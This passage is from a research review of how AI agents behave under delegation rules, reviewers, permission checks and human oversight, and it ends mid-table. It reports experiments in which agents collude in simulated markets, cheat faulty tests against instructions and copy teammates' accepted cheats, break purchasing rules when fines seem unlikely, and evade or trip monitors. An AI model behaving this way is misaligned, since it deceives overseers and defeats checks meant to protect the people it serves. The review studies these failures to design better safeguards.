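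Δ = *π*(correct) × *δ*(correct) + *π*(violating) × *δ*(violating) + *π*(suboptimal) × *δ*(suboptimal)

The rules themselves determine the direction of two of these effects. The gate never changes a correct proposal, so it cannot do worse than broad override there. It never improves a suboptimal proposal, so it cannot do better there. The experiment measures how large the effects are. Each figure below is in percentage points and comes from 96 tasks:

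| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct | Violating | Suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen3-8B | +88.5 | 0.0 | -2.1 |
| Spatial | Mistral Small 24B | +88.5 | 0.0 | -6.3 |
| Portfolio | Qwen3-8B | +59.4 | -2.1 | -51.0 |
| Portfolio | Mistral Small 24B | +40.6 | 0.0 | -87.5 |

On the spatial tasks, each reviewer with broad override spoiled 85 of 96 correct proposals. On the portfolio tasks, the reviewers spoiled fewer correct proposals and improved many suboptimal ones, so the better rule depends on the mix of proposals the reviewer receives. When Qwen reviews portfolios, the gate does better than broad override by 59.4 points on correct proposals, but worse by 2.1 points on violating ones and 51.0 points on suboptimal ones. If a strong agent's proposals are 80% correct, 5% violating and 15% suboptimal, the gate's expected advantage is 0.80 × 59.4 - 0.05 × 2.1 - 0.15 × 51.0, or about 39.8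 points. If a weaker agent's proposals are 30% correct, 10% violating and 60% suboptimal, the same calculation favours broad override by about 13.0 points.

With Mistral as the reviewer, the same shares give 19.4 points in favour of the gate and 40.3 points in favour of broad override. If no proposals break the requirement, the gate is better when more than 46% of proposals are correct with Qwen as the reviewer, or more than 68% with Mistral. Improving the agent that makes the proposals can therefore change which arrangement is best, even if the reviewer stays the same.

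These figures measure only whether the final choice is the best one. The gate also prevented reviewers from introducing new violations. With equal numbers of proposals in each state, it raised the share of portfolio decisions that met the requirement by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral. A principal for whom violations are much worse than missed improvements might prefer the gate even when Δ is negative.

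Ali also tried a milder remedy, asking the reviewer to choose explicitly whether to retain the proposal, replace it or escalate. Qwen retained all 48 correct proposals, but it also retained all 48 suboptimal ones and 19 of 48 violations. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals, each time with something worse. Neither model escalated in any of the 288 reviews. The explicit choice made Qwen passive and did not stop Mistral from replacing correct proposals, whereas the gate protects correct proposals however the reviewer behaves.

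Both models are small, and Ali ran them in compressed form on a single computer. Leading models would probably spoil far fewer correct proposals, so the formula is more useful to a designer than the effects measured here. The experiments also used requirements that a program could check perfectly. If the retailer's gate checks only the delivery record, it will protect a refund that is wrong for another reason.

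### How senior agents use their subordinates' work

A senior agent often has to turn several reports into one decision, and the result may look careful even if the agent only counted votes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, call the property they want to measure role integrity, which means that an agent still carries out the duties of its role when it acts on material from subordinates. Their benchmark, RI-Bench, changes that material in controlled ways and observes how the senior agent's output responds. It covers three duties, each in a setting based on real public records:

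- Weighing: a chair at an academic conference decides whether to accept a paper. Three vague reviews argue against the decision that the real conference made, and one specific review supports it.
- Verifying: a judge writes a ruling in a US Supreme Court case. One lawyer misstates a procedural fact, such as how the lower court ruled, but the judge has the correct record.
- Relaying: the chair of a UK parliamentary committee reports what witnesses said. Two witnesses each attach two limitations to a claim, such as a small sample or a short time period.

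Eight models took the senior roles, in 12,392 episodes. In half of the conditions, the prompt gave only the role and the task. In the other half, it also stated the duties, for example by telling the conference chair to decide independently. The table gives average failure rates, with the range across models in brackets:

| Duty | What counts as a failure | Role and task only | Duties also stated |
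|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | The decision follows the vague majority | 48% (20% to 71%) | 28% (19% to 36%) |
| Verifying | The ruling repeats the false fact | about 3% (0% to 7%) | about 3% (0% to 7%) |
| Relaying | A cited claim loses both limitations | 47% (20% to 65%) | 33% (20% to 61%) |

The agents did best where they could compare a statement with a record. Some may also have remembered these court cases from training. Stating the duties had little effect on how often judges repeated the error, but it raised the share of rulings that identified and corrected the error from 9% to 25%.

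The weighing figures may overstate the influence of the vague reviews, because a chair may reach the same view from the paper itself. When the models saw only the paper, they disagreed with the conference's real decision 31% of the time. The reviews therefore account for about 17 of the 48 points on average, ranging from none for Claude Opus 5 to 47 for GLM-5.3. Once the prompt stated the duties, the chairs followed the majority no more often than this baseline. But when three specific reviews supported the real decision, the chairs' agreement with them also fell, from 99% to 91%. Telling an agent to think independently seems to make it better at rejecting weak reviews, but also somewhat more likely to reject sound ones.

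A second layer of review added very little. An area chair read the reviews and made a recommendation, then a programme chair with access to the same material made the final decision. In the test with a vague majority, the programme chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. Even when instructed to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it agreed in 891 of 939. The area chair therefore had almost all the real authority, even though the programme chair had the formal authority to decide.

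General capability did not reliably predict how well a model performed the three duties. Claude Opus 5 came first on both a general capability index and the average across the duties, but GLM-5.3 came third of eight on the index and last on the average when the prompt did not state the duties. The set of models is small, and the average gives equal weight to three quite different failures.

Xie and colleagues used an AI judge to label the court and parliamentary results, and human readers did not always agree with it. Three people labelled the same sample of parliamentary reports, and their estimates of how often claims lost their limitations ranged from 14% to 85%. The comparisons between prompts are more reliable than the absolute rates. The study also did not run a matching test outside a hierarchy, so a single agent summarising the same documents might drop just as many limitations.

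### Authority that comes from a label

An agent can also gain influence from its job title, even if it has no right to decide. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents work in sequence to produce a patient's treatment plan. The second agent proposed the correct plan, based on clinical guidelines. The researchers gave the third agent the role of senior clinician and instructed it to reason badly, and it proposed a wrong plan. An auditor then checked for allergies and dosing errors, and a final agent wrote the plan.

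When the prompts for the last two agents did not mention the clinician's experience, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When the prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten runs and the auditor endorsed it each time, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can be mistaken. The test was small, with ten runs per condition on one constructed pipeline, but the reversal is striking because the clinician's advice was the same in both conditions.

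Labels had a smaller effect in a larger experiment, reported in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026). Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. When the peers were divided, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" raised this to 20.6%. It also reduced the share of wrong answers that the models corrected, from 32.7% to 30.4%.

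Agreement among the peers mattered more. The models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, but corrected only 51.5% of their wrong answers when all six gave the right one. This difference may arise partly because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder, and because the peers gave no reasons.

Qu and colleagues also increased the number of peers with titles from one to five. The models moved towards those peers' answer by about 30 percentage points more when it was right and 28 points more when it was wrong. However, the peers without titles always took the other side, so this result mixes the effects of titles and a growing majority. Asking the models to reason step by step made them better at resisting a unanimous wrong group, but also less likely to accept a correct answer.

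Agents defer more to some titles than to others. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss which of two texts was better, with one agent representing the general public and the other holding a title. On one set of texts, GPT-4o's agreement with the titled agent rose after the first exchanges by about 7 points when the title suggested expertise or personal respect, such as "specialist" or "mentor", and by about 3 points when it was based on formal position, such as "judge". The titled agents tended to keep their positions while the others changed theirs. The two models in this experiment, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are both old. The texts also had no right answer, so the study cannot show whether deference made the decisions worse.

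A retailer that names one of its agents "senior fraud expert" may therefore give it more influence over refunds than its permissions suggest.

### When review is worth having

In the first section, a check was worth having when *p* × *d* × *v* was greater than *c*, on the assumption that the checker never blocks a good decision. AI reviewers often do. Let *f* be the share of good decisions that review spoils and *w* the loss from each. Review is then worth having when:

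*p* × *d* × *v* > *c* + (1 - *p*) × *f* × *w*

Here *d* includes only the errors that review repairs, so a warning that the agent ignores does not add to it. If the check uses negligible resources and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, review helps when the agent's error rate *p* is above *f*/(*d* + *f*). This is the same break-even point as in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model of discussion.

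When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed its own answers in Tanveer's experiment, it corrected 9 of 48 wrong answers and spoiled 3 of 52 right ones. At these rates, review helps only if more than about 24% of the original answers are wrong. Here 48% were wrong, so review helped. The review mistakenly rejected 18 right answers. If the model had spoiled all of them, the threshold would have been about 65%, and review would have done harm. The reviewer gpt-oss-20b spoiled none of 52 right answers. With so small a sample, its true rate of spoiling right answers could still be nearly 6%, which would put its threshold at about 19%.

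Like discussion, review can therefore harm a strong agent. If an agent is right 98% of the time and self-review corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones at the same rates as before, review lowers its accuracy by about 5 points. A reviewer for such an agent has to be right when it objects, even if it misses many errors. This somewhat supports the view that better models need less structure around them.

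Review can still be worthwhile when errors are rare, if missing one is expensive. If a missed error costs 20 times as much as a spoiled good decision, as it might on the retailer's large claims, the error rate above which the same self-review is worthwhile falls from 24% to 1.5%.

Designers can also give the reviewer access to tests or original records, which should help it find real errors and raise fewer false alarms. An evidence gate protects good decisions even from a poor reviewer, but also blocks improvements the reviewer can't prove. The retailer could reasonably let a supervising agent block a refund when the records contradict the claim and pass its other doubts to staff. Ali suggests a hybrid of this kind but did not test one.

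## Experiments on written rules, permission checks and approval routes

Much of a delegation arrangement consists of standing rules that apply to every decision, whereas reviewers judge decisions one at a time. Researchers who test such rules on AI agents often call the whole set an institution, which has four parts: the rules agents receive, the record of who may do what, the enforcement, and the options an agent still has after a refusal.

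Delegation arrangements for an online retailer's refund agent could include a £200 limit in its instructions, a record of who granted that limit, a payment system that refuses larger transfers, and the chance to ask for approval or offer a replacement after a refusal. When agents pass work to other agents, the record needs more detail. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that the record should let people trace each permission back to a user and include conditions such as an expiry time.

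### Preventing a violation and blocking one

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compares six sets of rules and enforcement. It is the first study from POLIS, a research programme on institutions for AI agents. In its main experiment, an agent at an organisation called Alpha has a restricted file that needs a specialist's attention. Sending the file to a specialist at another organisation earns 10 points but breaks Alpha's rule unless the agent first gets approval, which lowers the score to 9. Using Alpha's own specialist earns 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the version of the experiment. The agent can take up to six actions, and a program determines which of them take effect and whether they break the rule.

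Four models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2, each went through 96 scenarios under every set of rules, which makes 384 episodes per set:

| Rules and enforcement | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on outside transfers | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule and the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
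| Check against a record that can change during the work | 22 | 93.2% |
| Check against the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

Without a rule, the violation rate rose from 0% when Alpha's own specialist yielded 10 points to 20.8% when it yielded 2. A check is only as reliable as the record it uses, and the check whose record could change during the work failed in 22 episodes.

There were no violations under either the detailed written rule or the check against the original permission. Agents given the written rule never attempted a forbidden action. Under the check, agents attempted forbidden actions in 51 episodes, and the check blocked every attempt. Unlike the written rule, the check doesn't depend on the model's compliance, but it works only if every action passes through it and the record it uses is correct. Like the evidence gate in Ali's experiments, the check relies on a record rather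 than on another model's opinion.

After a block, the agent kept control and could choose another action. In 44 of the 51 episodes, it then finished the task safely. If every block had ended the task, the share of tasks completed without a violation would have been 84.1%, lower than with no rule.

In a test beyond the main experiment, Abdullah X reworded the tasks without changing their meaning. Agents with the detailed written rule committed violations in 1.7% of episodes, while the check still let none through. Zero violations in 384 episodes is nevertheless compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%. In another test, on difficult cases with three more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, agents that were not given the rule broke it 40.3% of the time, while agents under either the detailed rule or the check never did.

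The written rule may also have made agents too cautious. The average score, after small deductions for blocked actions and approval requests, was 7.5 without a rule, 6.8 with the check and 6.2 with the detailed rule. That rule included an instruction to use Alpha's own specialist where possible, which probably led agents to accept 2 points when they would have earned 9 with approval.

This experiment can't show whether written rules or software checks are better in general, because agents under different arrangements also received different information. The scenario has three roles, but only one AI agent makes decisions, so the results are about how an agent chooses a route, not how a team behaves.

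### When a refusal leaves few options

Agents recovered much less often in simulated customer service. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) placed a permission check between five Qwen models and the tools of a retailer, an airline and a telecom company. Without the check, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that it would have refused, compared with none when it was in place. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the check, 68.9% when they received a bare refusal, and 70.9% when the refusal included the broken rule and a hint. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% is not significant.

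Across both kinds of refusal, the check stopped 1,702 tool calls, many of them repeats. The agents later carried out 34 of the refused actions in a permitted form after bare refusals, and 48 after explained ones. POLIS always offered a permitted route, but an airline agent that tries to cancel a non-refundable ticket may have none and should then stop, so these low numbers do not necessarily mean that the agents failed. In other cases, the agent only had to ask for the customer's confirmation, which was missing for 338 of the stopped calls. The check accepts a confirmation only once and only for the exact action proposed.

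In a second test by Sankar and colleagues, agents could read records but had no approval route for changing anything. Direct attempts to trick them into harmful actions succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9% without the check. But the share of legitimate tasks they completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

A check enforces only the rules that someone has turned into code. In the customer-service tasks, an AI judge found that agents had broken the company's wider policy in 9.7% of episodes without the check and 6.5% when the check's refusals came with explanations. The judge can make mistakes, so these rates are approximate.

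### When breaking the rule is profitable

Written rules did much worse in a simulated market. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. Each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not message each other but could see past prices and output. Firms in such a market can collude by each leaving one product mostly to its rival.

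In one version, the firms received a written ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, along with a warning that someone might monitor them. In another, a program watched the market for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. A firm could regain good standing by competing in both products again. The researchers ran each version 90 times:

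| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion for all six combinations of models. The written ban had mixed effects, and two firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it.

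This enforcement penalises violations after they occur instead of stopping them beforehand, and it was triggered in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say it should deter a firm that cares only about profit if *p* × *S* is at least as large as the gain from colluding, where *p* is the chance that the monitor detects the collusion and *S* is the resulting loss to the firm. For example, if colluding adds £100 to profit and the monitor detects it one time in four, the penalty has to cost the firm at least £400.

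The comparison is somewhat biased towards enforcement. The program penalised firms based on some of the measures that make up the collusion score, so a fall in the score partly results from the design. Firms under enforcement also received regular notices about their status and how to improve it, and no version had notices without fines.

The written rule may have worked better in POLIS because sending a file to another organisation is a single act that an agent can easily recognise as forbidden. Dividing a market happens gradually, and the firms had instructions to maximise long-run profit.

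Compliance also depends on the model and the rule's wording. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models the role of a purchasing assistant subject to an environmental regulation. Suppliers with the required certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across different wordings and fines, the models recommended a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. When the prompt plainly required certification and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve complied every time.

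Adding a weak penalty to the same rule could reduce compliance. Gemini 3 Flash complied in every case when the prompt mentioned no fine, but in only 34% when it mentioned a $2,400 fine and an unlikely audit. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so the fine would have deterred a profit-seeking buyer only if detection were certain. With a large fine and a likely audit, the model again complied in every case. A retailer that relies on a written rule should therefore be careful about telling its agent that audits are unlikely.

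### Information that changes behaviour

POLIS also tested whether information alone changes behaviour when enforcement stays the same. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and each could receive at most 30. In one version they knew about this cap, and in the other they did not. Abdullah X counted how often agents that needed fewer than 30 units asked for exactly 30:

| Agents' goal | Cap hidden | Cap visible | Cap visible, with an instruction to request only what the task needs |
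|---|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 0 of 256 | 7 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
| Everyone's total payoff | 2 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 0 of 256 |

The effect is small, but it suggests that an agent may treat a limit as a target. A refund agent that is told it can pay up to £200 might also need to be told that £200 is not the normal amount.

The effect was much larger in a game from *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026). Three agents have to contribute enough resources to reach a shared target, and if they fall short, the game removes one of them according to a rule. In single-round games with GPT-5.1, the game removed the agent with the fewest resources 81% of the time when the rule's text said that this agent would be removed, and 22% of the time when the text left this out but the rule worked in the same way. Leaving it out protected that agent less over several rounds, because agents could work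 out the rule from who had already been removed.

### How one agent's accepted cheat affects others

Agents can also learn what an organisation tolerates from its record of past work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The agents had instructions not to cheat the tests and to report any task they could not complete properly, but an automated system marked programs that passed the visible tests as accepted and all others as rejected.

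Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included a sentence explaining that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests.

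Rejecting the cheat reduced further cheating but did not prevent it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. A blocked violation can therefore still give other agents an example to follow. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would help.

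Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when the record marked it as accepted. After three rounds in networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, cheating on one problem reached 30% without warnings and 12% with them. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating also depends on the task.

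The model made a large difference too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating spreads between agents, but in its tests Claude Opus 4.7 often copied the cheating and GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. Review reduced cheating but also led to some good work being rejected.

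Vaid deliberately introduced the first cheat in most experiments, and no honest program could win acceptance. The system's rewards therefore conflicted with the written rule. Cheating would probably spread less in an organisation where honest work usually passes, but a retailer that counts every closed complaint as a success could create a similar conflict for its refund agents.

### From simulated rules to real organisations

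These experiments are good evidence that a rule can change agents' behaviour, because the researchers could change the rule while keeping the agents and the task fixed. In Chen's game, changing only the rule moved the average share of agents removed by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. But changing only the model moved it by 31 to 68 points, depending on the rule. Removing the agent with the most resources was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for four of the other six models. A company therefore cannot assume that a rule that worked with one model will work with another.

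The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often agents would break rules at work. Their tasks are short, and a program can usually detect whether an agent has broken the rule. In a real organisation, people may disagree about what a rule means, and the records may be wrong. Estimates of violation rates have to come from deployed systems and reports of real incidents.

Approval is also unrealistically easy in POLIS, where the agent gives up one point for it and never has to wait for a busy manager. An approval route that takes three days may work much less well than the same route in a simulation, especially if only a written rule stops the agent from going ahead without approval. When Okamoto and colleagues stated the regulation neutrally, mentioned a small fine and had an employee press for a quick purchase, none of the twelve models complied more than 9% of the time, and an extra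 instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one.

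## Experiments on people who share decisions with AI

An approval route protects a retailer only if the approver can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Many researchers have tested this ability by comparing people working alone, an AI working alone, and people working with the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with the AI did worse than the better of the two did alone.

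### What people add to an AI's answer

Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. It allows comparisons between experiments that score different things, such as accuracy and the quality of a text. Compared with people alone, the combinations did better (*g* = 0.64). Compared with whichever party was better alone, the results were:

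| Comparisons included | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 370 | -0.23 | -0.39 to -0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | -0.27 | -0.44 to -0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | -0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people alone | -0.54 | -0.71 to -0.37 |
| People better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI therefore usually helped people, but an organisation that knew whether the person or the AI was stronger would have done better, on average, to use the stronger one alone. In practice, the organisation has to choose before it sees the scores. The comparison also makes the combination look slightly worse than it is, because the baseline is the higher of two noisy scores.

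The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and is not significantly different from zero, although it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

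One experiment in the review shows why it matters who is better alone. People saw an AI's prediction and then made the final decision, using the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

To reach 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also rejected any of its right answers. On the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. For example, if they corrected a third of the AI's errors, they must have rejected about 18% of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

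Over-reliance means following an AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The same person can do both, so training staff to trust an AI either more or less may only replace one kind of error with the other.

The review's average is now mainly of historical interest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor for any particular system. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the average mostly describes one delegation arrangement. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. The gain in those experiments was 0.22, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

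### Dividing cases instead of giving advice

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) compared several arrangements on the same task. In 2024, the researchers asked people on an online platform to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct judgment. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against known answers.

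In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the AI alone (73.3%). But they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others, as three points on the fitted curve show:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person decides after seeing the estimate |
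|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure and less accurate when it was confident. This suggests a rule for dividing decisions between them. If the AI's estimate is *x*, the AI is right with probability max{*x*, 1 − *x*}. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees the estimate is right. The AI should decide whenever max{*x*, 1 − *x*} is greater than *V*(*x*), which in this experiment meant estimates below 33% or above 69%.

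Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, registered the arrangements for a second stage before running it. They planned for 2,000 new participants, each judging eight statements under every arrangement. The results, with the AI's own accuracy for comparison, were:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
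| People, seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, seeing only a low, middle or high estimate | 72.5% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than having the AI advise people on all of them, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. It also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting the statements left to the AI. The AI took the statements it was confident about, and showing people its estimates for the rest made no significant difference. A program that combined people's own probability estimates with the AI's would have been 75.3% accurate, so a more elaborate arrangement could have gained little.

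In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose patients from a set of 324 past cases. The researchers always showed the radiologists the chest X-ray and varied whether they also provided an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI, an image classifier published in 2019, used only the X-ray. Most of the conditions being diagnosed have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

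The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened when the AI was unsure. Seeing the predictions also slowed them by about 4%. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

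Agarwal and colleagues used these results to calculate the best division of cases for one type of finding, cloudy areas in the lungs. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. The AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, but people should take part in about 51% of cases if it costs far more. The most accurate division would make fewer errors than radiologists working alone and save $4.90 in time per patient. Few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They did not test this division in a new experiment, although they did test one for fact-checking.

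A retailer could apply the same idea by letting its refund agent decide the claims it is confident about and sending the rest to staff. The retailer would first have to adjust the agent's stated confidence using past claims with known outcomes, because the models in earlier sections were often overconfident. The exact cut-offs from fact-checking would not apply, because a wrong decision on a £1,500 claim costs much more than one on a £40 claim.

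### Why people use good advice badly

A person who combined all the evidence correctly would never do worse on average because they saw an AI's estimate. If decisions also took that person no time, there would be no reason to let the AI decide alone. The case for dividing work between people and AI depends partly on human mistakes, and the two experiments found different kinds of mistakes.

Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In the model that best fits their estimates, the weight on the AI's evidence was 0.26 and the weight on their own was 0.88, where a correct reasoner would use 1 for both. They also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

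Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition before anyone looks at the image. The radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds at two to one in favour of the condition, or 67%, and the AI produces the same odds from the same shadow. If the AI's estimate is based on nothing else, it adds no information and the probability stays at 67%. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as independent evidence and gives both full weight multiplies the odds to four to one, or 80%.

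This error helps explain why uncertain predictions did harm. When the AI put the chance of a condition between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Simply telling radiologists to give the AI more weight could therefore make this mistake worse.

The fact-checkers gave the AI's estimates about the right weight, but were too sure of their own judgments. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the slight underweighting of the AI's estimates would add 0.1. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust outside advice but misjudge their own abilities. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests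 on one experiment with each group.

Fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, which fits the economic prediction that people put in less effort when AI is reliable. Spending less time had only a small effect on the quality of their own judgments.

In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, who worked on both experiments, suggests two remedies, training people to combine evidence better and training the AI to concentrate on information that people are not already using. The second could make the AI a better adviser even if it became less accurate on its own. Greenwood and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about delegates.

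### What a stronger model changes

GPT-4o is now an old model. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the fact-checking results would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using web search. They combined Sol's estimates for 5,000 statements with the first-stage data on how people respond to an estimate:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every statement | 73.3% | 86.4% |
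| People decide every statement after seeing the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people under this division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement was slightly more accurate than leaving them out when the AI was GPT-4o, but with Sol it would be 3.4 points less accurate. Under the best division of decisions between people and Sol, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, which would raise accuracy by only 0.3 points over Sol alone.

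The model matters more than the arrangement here. But the gap between the best and worst of the three arrangements grows from 2.4 points with GPT-4o to 3.7 with Sol, because people with the final say would override a better adviser. A company that used the best division with GPT-4o would gain 11 points by switching to Sol, but only 7.3 if it also went back to having people decide everything. Better models may therefore make human involvement less valuable without making the arrangement less important.

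These figures assume that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. People might defer more to a model with a better reputation, which would narrow the gap. Sol is also probably more accurate than the table shows. When the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, they traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

### When the AI decides and people can object

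Neither experiment tested an arrangement in which the AI decides and a person can object afterwards. Its success would depend on whether people notice errors in finished answers, and Recchia and colleagues found reasons to doubt that they do. In one of their studies, participants used online research to check long answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and became more confident even in the wrong ones.

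In their other study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people assisted by a language model had outperformed both the model and unassisted people. They suggest that assisted people may have succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. On factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to answer correctly.

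A right to object is therefore most promising where the person has separate information, as the radiologists did with clinical histories. At the retailer, a customer knows whether the coffee machine arrived broken and will object to a wrongful refusal. But a customer who receives an unjustified refund has no reason to complain, so the retailer would still need its own check on refunds.

The order of decisions may also need to vary with risk. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) describes work by Dai and Singh on medical care, which recommends that AI screen low-risk patients first and give a second opinion after a specialist for high-risk ones. For some intermediate-risk patients, where uncertainty is greatest, it was best not to use AI. This resembles the radiology result, in which uncertain predictions did the most harm.

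### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

What an employer calls an AI may also affect how carefully people check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. All managers in the same field received the same documents, but the stated author varied. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had written them, and others that a human employee named Alex had written them.

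Across all managers, the label had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It did have an effect among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents:

| Outcome in this subgroup | With the "AI tool" label | Change with the "AI employee" label |
|---|---|---|
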